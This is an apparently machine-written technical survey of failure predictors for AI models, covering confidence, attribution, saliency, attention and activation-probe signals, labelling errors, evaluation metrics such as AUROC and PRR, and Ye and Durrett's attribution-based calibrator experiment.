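# Predicting AI model failures by combining several explanation and saliency signals

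## What a failure predictor is and which signals it reads

A failure predictor is a second model, usually a small one, that estimates how likely an AI model's output on a given input is to be wrong. Users who don't know the right answer can use this estimate to decide whether to withhold the output, have a person check it or, in a partly automated car, return the steering to the driver. The estimates that need the least computation come directly from the AI model's output probabilities. Researchers have also based estimates on explanations of the model's behaviour, such as scores for how much each word of a question contributed to the answer, in the hope of finding errors that the probabilities don't reveal.

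*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) studies a network that answers questions about photographs by choosing among 3,000 possible answers. When asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?", the network correctly replied "very". The researchers then measured how much each word of the question had contributed to that reply. Only a few words, including "how" and "bricks", had much influence. "Symmetrical" had so little that when the researchers replaced it with "spherical", the network still answered "very". The second answer is wrong because bricks are not spherical, but the network still gave it the highest probability. The answer alone gives an observer no warning of this failure, but the word scores show that the adjective hardly affected the reply, even though the question depends on it.

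### The set-up

The base model, $f$, is the AI model whose failures we want to predict. For an input $x$, it returns an output $\hat{y} = f(x)$. A failure is an output that counts as wrong under a stated labelling rule, and we write $z = 1$ for a failure and $z = 0$ otherwise. When the base model picks from a fixed list of answers, $z = 1$ whenever $\hat{y}$ differs from the correct answer $y$. When the output is a summary or a steering angle, someone has to decide how large a deviation counts as a failure.

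A signal is one number computed for one input and its output, meant to vary with the chance of failure. A failure predictor is a function $g$ that takes $k$ signals and returns a score for how likely the output is wrong:

$$g(s_1, \dots, s_k) \approx P(z = 1 \mid s_1, \dots, s_k)$$

In the bricks example, $s_1$ could be the probability of "very" and $s_2$ the share of the word scores that falls on adjectives. The builder fits $g$ on past cases with known $z$ and applies it to new ones, where $y$ is unknown. The base model does not change. The probability in the formula refers to all cases with the same signal values. If 30 out of 100 such outputs were wrong in the past, the estimate for the next one is 0.3.

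The function can be as simple as a threshold on one signal. In a more complex case, Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, fed 163 signals per answer into a random forest, where many decision trees vote. They call the result a calibrator, and it estimates the chance that the base model is right rather than the chance that it fails. The name can mislead because calibration, in its older sense, means that about 70% of the answers given a 70% chance of being right are right, and a predictor can sort failures from successes without meeting that condition. Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, use the term "failure predictor" for a network that estimates steering errors.

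### The signals

**Output confidence** is a score computed from the base model's output probabilities, usually the largest one. Another choice is the entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is high when the probability is spread over many answers. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so people often score a whole answer by averaging the log-probabilities of its tokens. Two similar scores don't use the probabilities. The user can prompt the model to write its confidence in words, or sample the answer several times and take the share that agree, which is called self-consistency.

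*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that always outputs its most probable answer has, by construction, its highest confidence in that answer, right or wrong. This limits confidence as a signal of failure, but confidence is still usable because it varies between questions. The top probability may be 0.98 on one question and 0.3 on the next. Stated confidence can also be badly wrong. In *SciPredict*, a Scale AI test in which models forecast the results of scientific experiments, answers with very high stated confidence were right only about 20% of the time.

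**Attributions** are scores for the parts of an input (words, pixels, table columns), one per part, for how much each contributed to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced one widely used method, integrated gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It starts from a baseline input $x'$ that carries no information, such as an empty question, and moves in a straight line from $x'$ to the real input $x$. At each point on the way, the gradient gives the change in the output probability $F$ for a small change in part $i$. The attribution adds these up:

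$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference in probability between the real input and the empty one, so each part's attribution is its share of that difference. Two other methods, LIME and SHAP, don't use gradients. They mask many different subsets of the words, record the output probability each time, fit a linear model to the results, and use each word's coefficient as its attribution.

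Text generation complicates this because each word the model writes becomes an input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of translating "The dog is black" into "Le chien est noir". If all earlier text can receive attribution, the attribution for "noir" falls mostly on "Le chien est", but if only the prompt can, it falls on "black". Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading the first result as evidence that the prompt did not matter. This matters for failure prediction because, in a summary, a low share of attribution on the source document may reflect only that the model's own earlier words could receive attribution too.

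**Saliency maps** show attributions over an image's pixels or patches, with bright regions marking what the output depended on. A failure predictor can use a summary of the map, such as how concentrated it is, or take the whole map as an image input.

**Attention statistics** come from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In each layer, units called attention heads give every token a set of weights, summing to one, that set how much information it draws from each token available to it. A typical statistic is the share of weight on the question. An attention weight describes one step of the computation, so a word can have a large weight and little effect on the final output.

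**Internal activations** are the numbers the network computes between input and output, often thousands per token. A probe, usually a linear classifier, combines them into one score. Kumaran and colleagues read the activations at the line break directly after the answer, where the network can draw on both the question and the complete answer. Researchers can also break activations into more interpretable features and trace how these influence one another in an attribution graph.

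**Perturbation measures** record how much the output changes when the input is altered. Whether a change is a bad sign depends on the alteration. A harmless prefix such as "in not many words" should not affect the answer, so a change is a bad sign. Replacing "symmetrical" with "spherical" should change the answer, and Mudrakarta and colleagues call the failure to change overstability. If one signal pooled both kinds of alteration, their effects would partly cancel out.

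The signals differ a good deal in what they require:

| Signal | Access to the base model | Rough cost beyond the answer itself |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | Output probabilities | None |
| Stated confidence, self-consistency | Output text | One further query, or several further answers |
| Attributions by LIME or SHAP | Output probabilities for altered inputs | Ye and Durrett ran 2,048 queries per question-answering example and about 512 per example on shorter inputs |
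| Attributions by integrated gradients | Gradients | One gradient computation per step along the path |
| Saliency maps | Gradients or layer activations | About one backward pass for the simplest methods |
| Attention statistics | Attention weights | Almost none |
| Internal activations | Hidden states | Almost none per output, plus labelled cases to fit the probe |
| Perturbation measures | Outputs | One query per altered input |

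Someone who can reach the base model only through a paid interface cannot read its gradients, attention or activations, so they have to pay for the queries needed to estimate attributions. Ye and Durrett list this expense as a limitation of their method. Someone with the model's weights can get attention and activations with little extra computation when the model produces its answer. A fair comparison should also account for the number of queries. Those used for one LIME explanation could instead produce many answers to the same question, so self-consistency with the same query budget is a stronger baseline than a single probability.

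### Why an explanation might reveal an error, and why it might not

Explanations can help predict failures because a person can often tell from a question which words the answer has to depend on. If the output did not depend on those words, the model probably took a shortcut that can fail on other inputs. Ye and Durrett apply this to proper nouns: a model that gives them little weight is more likely to be wrong, because passages designed to mislead a model typically contain a plausible sentence about the wrong person or place. In an example from Mudrakarta and colleagues, the word "Super" had low attribution in the question "Who did Kubiak take the place of after Super Bowl XXIV?", and the network changed its answer once the passage also contained a sentence about a replacement after "Champ Bowl XXV". Attributions can also reveal shortcuts that nobody would have thought to test for. *Axiomatic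 Attribution for Deep Networks* reports a question classifier in which the name "Charles" triggered the yes/no category.

One objection to predicting failures from attributions is that the formula for integrated gradients does not include the correct answer $y$. Attributions divide the probability of the model's output among the input features, using the same arithmetic whether the output is right or wrong. They describe which features the model used, but not whether it used them correctly. A model can give a wrong answer while relying on relevant features, or a right answer while relying on irrelevant ones.

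Sometimes a model's attributions look bad but its answer is right. Mudrakarta and colleagues examined a network that answers questions about tables by selecting operations to run on them. For "which nation earned the most gold medals?", one of the selected operations was "first", which picks the first row. The answer was correct because the table happened to list nations by rank. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) deletes the question, and the models still return some correct answers, since a passage may contain only a few plausible answers.

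A network can also fail because it relies on a sensible word. In the question "Where according to gross state product does Victoria rank in Australia?", the word "Australia" had high attribution. A false lead about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand did not cause an error, but the same false lead with "Australia" in place of "New Zealand" did.

Explanation signals relate to failure only statistically, and the relation depends on how often the base model's shortcuts work on the data at hand. Suspicious attributions go with correct answers as long as the tables list nations by rank, but with errors once the rows are shuffled. Output confidence has the same limitation in principle, since its formula does not contain $y$ either. Determining which predicts failure better requires labelled cases.

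### Explaining, predicting failure and recognising unfamiliar inputs

People use the same attribution scores for different tasks, and success in one does not imply success in another. An explanation of a prediction succeeds if it is faithful to the model's computation, whether the prediction is right or wrong. A failure predictor succeeds if it separates wrong outputs from right ones, so it can use even an unfaithful explanation if the scores vary with error. Recognising an unfamiliar input means judging whether $x$ resembles the base model's training data, which can be done without considering the output.

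Unfamiliarity is the easiest of these to mistake for failure, because models fail more often on unfamiliar data, but the two overlap only partly. The base model in Ye and Durrett's question-answering work was trained on SQuAD, a dataset of Wikipedia passages. It gave exactly the right answer to about 85% of SQuAD questions and 53% of questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset it had not trained on. A failure predictor that flagged exactly the unfamiliar inputs would therefore miss every failure on SQuAD and wrongly flag the 53% of TriviaQA questions that the model got right.

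Failure predictors use some of the same signals as systems that detect unfamiliar or altered inputs. The main predictor that Ye and Durrett compare theirs against uses the five highest output probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. Kamath and colleagues first proposed these features for telling unfamiliar questions from familiar ones. Mohseni and colleagues distinguish their failure predictor for a steering model from earlier networks that used saliency maps to detect images altered by an attacker.

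### Beating confidence and adding information

Output confidence requires no extra computation, so a combination of signals is useful only if it separates failures from successes better than confidence alone. Some researchers use a stricter baseline. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares hidden states with a combination of confidence and text length, because length also requires no extra computation and can correlate with errors.

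A combination can clear that bar and still contain useless parts. Suppose that attributions, attention statistics and perturbation measures all vary mainly with how hard the question is. Each of them then predicts failure by itself, and the whole set predicts it hardly better than any single one. A signal $s$ adds information to a set $S$ already in use only if

$$P(z = 1 \mid S, s) \neq P(z = 1 \mid S)$$

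for at least some cases, which means that among outputs with identical values of $S$ the failure rate still varies with $s$. A signal that predicts failure alone but adds little or nothing in this sense is redundant.

One way to check what each signal contributes is to add signals in steps. Kumaran and colleagues predict whether a model will accept or reject its own answer. They fit a regression on token log-probabilities, fit it again with stated confidence included, and compare the two. Another way is to remove signals. *CrossHallu* (2026), a study of detecting hallucinations (fluent statements that are false or unsupported), starts with attention, hidden-state and probability signals together and removes one group at a time. The two procedures can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of signals. If two signals carry the same information, whichever is added first seems to help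 a great deal, but removing either one alone seems to make no difference.

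## Labelling failures, choosing a metric and setting the baseline

Building a failure predictor first requires past outputs with a known $z$. Some tasks have exact answers to check against. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) give models arithmetic problems and accept an answer within 0.001 or 1% of the true value. The tolerance is still a choice, since 10,050 counts as correct under the 1% rule when the true value is 10,000.

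Free text is harder to check. Researchers often score how far an answer overlaps with a reference answer and count everything below a threshold as a failure. ROUGE-L, a common score, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. The usual version also penalises extra words, so a long correct answer can fall below a threshold that suits short ones. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, list published studies with ROUGE-L thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0. When they compared such rules with human labels for 450 answers, some agreed with people no better than chance because the threshold was badly chosen. A threshold for steering errors can go wrong in the same way.

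Language model judges came closest to the human labels in that comparison. The usual judge sees the question, a reference answer and the base model's answer. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), it decides only whether the two answers match, without giving its own view of what is correct. Matching is easy when answers are short. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) checked 100 outputs by hand and found one judging error, on a long paraphrase.

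Judging an answer is harder without a reference answer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had a model with web search check the names, dates and citations in long answers. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 labels. In passages with planted errors, the same procedure found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

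When failures are rare, a high agreement rate can be misleading, because two raters who mark nearly everything "correct" will mostly agree by chance. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, report that their judge and human annotators agreed on 84.1% of reasoning steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was only 0.26. The annotators' kappa with one another was only 0.42, so some of the disagreement comes from the task itself.

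*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that the same judge model can give different labels under different prompts, and that some reference answers in TriviaQA are wrong.

The final choice is which answer to label. Some researchers label the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token. Others sample, say, 20 answers to the question and use the majority label. If the most-probable-token answer is right but 11 of the 20 samples are wrong, the first method records a success and the second a failure. A signal computed from one answer should be paired with that answer's label.

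### How wrong labels distort the result

Santilli and colleagues work out what labelling errors do to AUROC, the chance that a random failure gets a higher failure score than a random success. Let $a$ be the share of outputs labelled correct that really are correct, and $b$ the share of outputs labelled failures that really failed. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the signal, their formula simplifies to

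$$\text{measured AUROC} - 0.5 = (a + b - 1)\,(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

With $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.80$, a predictor with a true AUROC of 0.90 has a measured AUROC of 0.80. Every signal's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor, so with enough data the signals still rank in the same order.

Rare failures make this much worse, because false flags then outnumber real ones. At the error rates Obeso and colleagues measured on planted errors, a judge checking 10,000 entities, 2% of them wrong, would flag 161 real errors and about 1,550 correct entities. A perfect failure predictor would score about 0.54 against these labels.

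The same arithmetic gives a ceiling of about 0.82 at any base rate, yet Obeso and colleagues' best probes reached 0.90 on labels from this judge. The judge may make fewer mistakes on real outputs than on planted errors, or the probes, which were trained on the judge's labels, may have partly learned to reproduce its mistakes. One precaution is to use different judge models for the training and test labels, as *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* does.

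Labelling errors that vary with the signal favour some signals over others, rather than just shrinking all the scores. The probability of a whole answer falls with every added token, and ROUGE-L penalises long answers. A long correct answer therefore tends to get both low confidence and a false failure label, so the confidence score is counted as predicting a failure that never happened. In the comparison by Santilli and colleagues, answer length alone did about as well as serious methods under overlap-based labels, but came last under judge labels. An explanation statistic that grows with the number of words could be overrated in the same way, which is one reason to compare outputs of similar length.

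A modest number of human labels can partly correct for an LLM judge's errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use them to estimate how often the judge errs in each direction and then correct the average score. This gives a better estimate of the base rate, but the builder still doesn't know which individual labels are wrong.

### Why the outputs must come from the base model

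Zhao and colleagues could not use existing public datasets of labelled reasoning steps, because these contain only text and labels. The signals they used describe the computation in which a particular model wrote a particular step, so they had to generate and label new outputs from their base model, Llama 3.1 8B. The same applies to attributions, because if another model wrote the answer, the base model's gradients on that text describe an answer the base model might never have given.

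Activation probes depend less on which model wrote the text. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on five models and tested each on text written by the others. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the value for a model's own text. The probes seem to detect whether the model processing a statement represents it as false, largely regardless of which model wrote it. This result doesn't apply to signals meant to explain how the base model reached its own answer.

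### Choosing what to predict

An internal signal can register that something is wrong without predicting a wrong answer. Goel and colleagues tested this on problems of two to four steps, with the answers to earlier steps already in the prompt. They replaced one earlier answer with a false one, for example a value that was too high by one, and trained a linear probe on the activations to tell altered prompts from clean ones. For any signal $s$ they then computed two scores:

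$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{detect}} = P\big(s(\text{altered}) > s(\text{clean})\big)$$

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{fail}} = P\big(s(\text{altered, spoiled}) > s(\text{altered, not spoiled})\big)$$

A problem counts as spoiled if the model solves it with the clean prompt and gets it wrong with the altered one. In all five models (3 to 8 billion parameters), the probe's detection score was above 0.98, but its failure score was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is chance level.

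The gap shows that detecting an error in the prompt is a poor substitute for predicting its effect. It is weaker evidence that activations contain no information about failure, since the probe learned only to recognise altered prompts. The failure label is also unusual, because the paper's formula counts a problem as "not spoiled" when the model gets it wrong with both prompts. The models solved only 13% to 31% of the clean problems, so most "not spoiled" cases are wrong answers too. A probe trained directly on whether the final answer is wrong would be a fairer test.

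Stated confidence may have a similar problem. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence. A later prompt asked them to choose between showing the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". Kumaran measured how well each confidence signal predicted this choice and how well it predicted correctness, and took the difference:

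$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, the average difference was +0.16 for stated confidence and near zero for a confidence score calculated from the probabilities of the answer options.

A positive difference could arise even if stated confidence reflected only evidence about correctness. If a model withholds an answer whenever its confidence is below some cut-off, confidence predicts withholding almost perfectly but predicts correctness only as well as the evidence allows. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the probability-based score could predict linearly. In the models that answer without a reasoning trace, the remainder still predicted withholding (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49).

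This supports the paper's title, although the probability-based score is only a stand-in for the evidence the model had. It is a weaker stand-in for models that reason at length, for which stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of seven comparisons. A builder who used a model's own refusals as failure labels would still risk choosing a signal that predicts the model's willingness to answer.

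### What the metrics measure and what they hide

**AUROC** uses only the order of the scores, and its expected value doesn't depend on the base rate, which here is how often the base model fails. It therefore doesn't show how many false alarms a user would see, and a failure predictor for a poor model can have a higher AUROC than one for an excellent model.

**AUPR**, the area under the precision–recall curve, depends on the base rate. Recall is the share of failures that the predictor catches, precision is the share of its alarms that are right, and AUPR averages precision over all levels of recall. A random predictor has an AUPR equal to the base rate, which makes values from different datasets hard to compare. On a set of Boolean logic steps, Zhao and colleagues report an AUROC of 75.87% and an AUPR of 0.97%. Only 0.2% of the steps were wrong, so this AUPR is about five times the chance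 level, though most alarms would still be false. AUPR also depends on which class counts as positive. If successes are the positive class and make up 98% of outputs, even a random predictor has an AUPR of 0.98.

**The false positive rate at 95% recall** is the share of successes that the predictor flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the failures. It describes only one threshold on the curve, and it is unstable when there are few failures. With 200 failures, the ten with the lowest scores determine the threshold, so a few wrong labels can change it a lot. Zhao and colleagues' method had a rate of 37.09% on arithmetic steps, compared with 63.33% for the best competing method.

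What a rate of 37% means in use depends on the base rate. Take 10,000 cases of which 2% are failures:

| | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 200 | 9,800 |
| Flagged | 190 | about 3,630 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 6,170 |

When 2% of cases are failures, only about 5% of the predictor's alarms are correct. If 20% of cases were failures, about 39% of the same predictor's alarms would be correct. The predictor still has some use at 2%, because the failure rate among unflagged cases is only about 0.16%, and checking the flagged 38% of cases finds 95% of the failures. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the effort of a check compares with the harm of a missed failure.

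**Risk–coverage curves** suit systems that withhold their riskiest outputs. Coverage is the share of outputs the system still gives, and risk is the failure rate among them. A lower area under the curve (AURC) is better. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) points out that the curve also depends on the base model's accuracy. A group of models voting together can have a lower curve than a single model because it makes fewer errors, even if its confidence scores are no better at identifying them.

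Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, add that AURC puts too much weight on high-confidence failures. Among 100 outputs, a failure at the top of the confidence ranking adds about seven times as much to the area as one at rank 50, because the top output stays in even the smallest retained sets, where one failure is a large share. Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of retained failures by the total number of outputs, which reduces the factor to about two. Switching to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets.

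**The prediction rejection ratio** starts from the average quality of the outputs that remain as the system rejects more and more of them. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) defines it as

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{signal}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

Here the oracle always rejects the worst output first. The ratio is 0 for random rejection, 1 for a perfect order and negative for an order worse than random. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) prefers this ratio because the two reference curves make it less sensitive to the balance of labels. The ratio also works with continuous quality scores, so summaries don't have to be divided into successes and failures.

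Because of the division, the ratio doesn't show how much improvement was possible. A ratio of 0.8 can mean a large improvement for a weak base model but a tiny one for a model that fails 1% of the time. Two ratios may also cover different ranges of rejection rates. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) computes the ratio only up to a rejection rate of 50%, because few users would accept a system that rejected more of its outputs.

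**Calibration error** asks whether the scores are right as probabilities. The usual version sorts the outputs into bins by predicted failure chance. In each bin $b$, with $n_b$ of the $N$ outputs, it compares the average prediction $\bar{g}_b$ with the actual failure rate $\bar{z}_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar{g}_b - \bar{z}_b \rvert$$

Calibration error does not measure how well a predictor separates failures from other outputs. If 2% of outputs fail, a predictor that always returns 0.02 has a calibration error of zero but cannot distinguish any output from any other. Some scores, such as the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome), measure ranking and calibration together. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) warns that such scores can make the result harder to interpret when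 a user needs only one of the two.

### The baselines to beat

An AUROC of 0.80 means little until the reader knows what cheaper signals achieve on the same cases. These are the ones an explanation-based predictor should have to beat:

| Baseline | How to compute it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | Top probability for the answer, or the lowest or average top probability over its tokens | One doubtful token can disappear in the average |
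| Entropy | Spread of the output probabilities, averaged over tokens or taken at its peak | Several phrasings of one answer raise it |
| Answer length | Number of tokens | Some labelling rules penalise length |
| Token position | Place of the token or step in the output | A rival to internal signals when error rates change along an output |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model | Many models give nearly the same rating every time |
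| Self-consistency | Share of sampled answers that agree | The model can repeat the same mistake |
| Trained classifier over all of these | Fit it on the labelled cases that the explanation-based predictor uses | Needs the same care with training and test data |

How well entropy predicts failures varies with the task. For short trivia answers by Llama 3.1 8B, Obeso and colleagues found that entropy had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.92 for a linear probe on the activations. For long factual answers by the same model, entropy fell to 0.74 while the probe reached 0.85. Comparing them only on long answers would overstate the general advantage of internal signals.

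How much stated confidence reveals about errors varies from model to model. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, gave 20 models 524 questions each. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it, which gives a confidence score from 0 to 3. Cacioli sorted the models into three groups by whether these choices looked informative:

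| Group | Models | Mean AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 14 | 0.624 |
| Indeterminate | 3 | 0.554 |
| Invalid | 3 | 0.357 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest AUROC, 0.717. Its accuracy rose from 92.7% on all questions to 98.7% on the 30% with the highest confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.6% of its answers and was equally accurate on the answers it kept and those it withdrew, so its confidence did not help to select correct answers. The difference between the groups of models is partly built in, because the sorting and the AUROC use the same kind of choice. When Cacioli sorted the models on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, the difference shrank but never reversed. All results come from one set of questions, and a finer confidence scale could raise the AUROC of models that keep nearly all their answers.

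DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of 0.031. It was right on 98.6% of the answers it withdrew and on only 25.3% of those it kept. A system that showed users only the most confident tenth of its answers would have an accuracy of 11.3%. Reversing the sign of the score raises the AUROC to 0.969, higher than that of any other model in the study. A predictor fitted on labelled cases would learn this reversal, while someone who trusted the stated confidence would favour the answers most likely to be wrong. On the questions about metacognition, however, the model's AUROC was 0.504, so a reversed score would be no better than guessing.

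The trained classifier belongs among the baselines because an explanation-based predictor learns from labelled failures which signals matter and in which direction, while a raw confidence score does not. Comparing only those two would partly measure the benefit of training on labels. Kumaran made the comparison fairly and found no advantage for the internal signal. A probe on the activations of Gemma 4 31B predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.66, roughly the same as a combination of two forms of stated confidence and the probability-based score.

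## Signals from word and feature attributions

Few researchers have compared an attribution-based predictor with a classifier trained on the same cases using signals that take little compute. The result depends heavily on how they computed the attributions and how they turned one score per word into a fixed list of signals.

### LIME and SHAP as one regression

LIME and SHAP both fit a small linear model around a single input. Take an input $x$ of $n$ words, and let $z$ be a list of $n$ zeros and ones that records which words stay (1) and which the method masks (0). The masked input is $h_x(z)$, and $p(h_x(z))$ is the probability that the base model still gives to its original output. Ye and Durrett write both methods as the same weighted regression:

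$$\min_{\phi}\; \sum_{z \in Z} \pi_x(z)\Big[p(h_x(z)) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i z_i\Big]^2 + \Omega(\phi)$$

The coefficient $\phi_i$ is the attribution of word $i$, roughly the probability that the word adds when it is present, averaged over many combinations of the other words. The term $\Omega$ penalises large coefficients. The kernel $\pi_x(z)$ sets how much each masked input counts, and this is where the two methods differ:

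$$\pi^{\text{LIME}}_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-d_{\cos}/\sigma^2\big) \qquad\qquad \pi^{\text{SHAP}}_x(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

Here $d_{\cos}$ is the cosine distance between the masked and the full input, $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls with distance, and $|z|$ is the number of words kept. For a ten-word question and $\sigma = 0.5$, measuring the distance on the zeros and ones, the weights are:

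| Words kept | LIME weight | SHAP weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.0014 |
| 9 | 0.81 | 0.1 |

LIME mostly fits nearly complete inputs. SHAP gives equal weight to nearly complete and nearly empty inputs, because a word's own effect is easiest to isolate when it is the only word present or the only one missing. But a question cut down to one word rarely means anything, and Ye and Durrett suggest this is why LIME did slightly better than SHAP in their question-answering tests.

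Both methods are also affected by how the base model reacts to the masks themselves. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) cites evidence that masked inputs are often unlike anything in the training data, which can make predictions erratic and inflate confidence. The attributions can then change drastically depending on what replaces the masked features. A failure predictor can still work despite some distortion if the distortion is the same in training and in use, but anyone who changes the mask token has to refit the predictor.

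Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from an empty input to the real one, avoids masking individual words. However, a network represents each word as a vector of numbers, and the method returns a separate attribution for each number, so these must be combined into one score per word. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (Tang, Fomicheva and Specia, 2022) adds the attributions up. *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar, 2024) instead takes the length of the vector they form. If a word's attributions are 0.3 and −0.3, its score is 0 under the first rule and 0.42 under the second. Only the first rule keeps the sign and ensures that the scores of all words sum to the change in output probability.

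### From attributions to a fixed set of signals

Most failure predictors need the same number of signals for every case, but a question has one attribution per word, so the number varies with its length. For example, the five words in "Who founded Amazon in 1994?" might have attributions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1.

**Attribution entropy** measures how widely the attributions spread. The builder divides each absolute attribution by the sum of all of them to get shares $q_i$, then computes $H = -\sum_i q_i \ln q_i$. Here $H$ is 1.36 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), while an even spread over five words would give $\ln 5 = 1.61$. The usual hypothesis is that a model relies on a few words when it answers correctly, so entropy should be higher when it fails.

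**The share of the top items** is simpler. "Amazon" holds 50% of the attribution, and "Amazon" and "founded" together hold 70%.

**Word-class sums** use grammar. A tagger labels each word with properties, such as "proper noun" or "proper noun in the question", and the signal for property $v$ adds up the attributions of all words that have it:

$$F(v, x, \phi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{v \in V(x_i)\}\,\phi_i$$

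where $V(x_i)$ is the set of properties of word $x_i$. The proper-noun sum is 0.5 here. If "in" had the 0.5 and "Amazon" only 0.1, the entropy and the top share would be exactly the same, but the proper-noun sum would fall to 0.1. Only the word-class sum registers that the model relied on the wrong word.

Entropy also grows with the number of words, because the maximum is $\ln n$. Dividing by $\ln n$ gives 0.84 in the example and makes inputs of different lengths easier to compare. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses this normalisation on models that write out long reasoning, and describes it as only a partial correction. In that paper, the normalised entropy still varied along the output, generally rising or staying level and then dropping sharply near the end. A predictor that compares an early step with a late one would therefore partly be measuring their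 positions in the output.

Entropies from different attribution methods are not comparable either. In a test on toxic comments, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that integrated gradients spread attribution over more words than SHAP. The base model correctly classified one harmless comment with a probability of 0.997, yet the comment's attributions were fairly flat, with top values of 0.221 for "away", 0.195 for "war" and 0.165 for the function word "to".

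### Ye and Durrett's controlled test

Ye and Durrett designed their experiment to test whether attributions help beyond everything else in the predictor. Their base model was RoBERTa, a 2019 language model trained to answer questions on SQuAD, which they applied to three other datasets. In SQuAD-Adv, every passage ends with an added sentence that resembles the question but contains a wrong answer. TriviaQA pairs trivia questions with web text, and many HotpotQA questions need several steps of reasoning. For each dataset, they trained a random forest on 500 labelled answers, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 20 random splits.

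The control uses the five highest output probabilities, two lengths, and 78 word-class features that describe the text without attributions. The full predictor adds 78 attribution sums for the same word classes. If the presence of proper nouns in a question were enough for the prediction, the control would do just as well.

The measure is the area under the coverage–F1 curve. F1 scores the word overlap between the given and the correct answer, and the curve plots the average F1 of the answers that remain as the system withholds those with the lowest predicted reliability. A random order gives, on average, the F1 of the base model, which makes a useful floor:

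| Signals | Number | SQuAD-Adv | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random order) | 0 | 68.0 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| Largest probability | 1 | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Top five probabilities, two lengths | 7 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Control: these and word classes | 85 | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.6 |
| Control and SHAP sums | 163 | 82.9 | 78.2 | 77.8 |
| Control and LIME sums | 163 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |

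The LIME predictor outperformed the control by an average of 6.4 points on SQuAD-Adv, 1.1 on TriviaQA and 1.6 on HotpotQA. The standard deviations across splits were 1.4, 0.2 and 0.4, so the small gains are consistent, at least for these datasets and this base model. On SQuAD-Adv, the quarter of answers that the LIME predictor rated most reliable had an F1 of 92.3, compared with 82.9 for the control. The base model scores about 92 on ordinary SQuAD.

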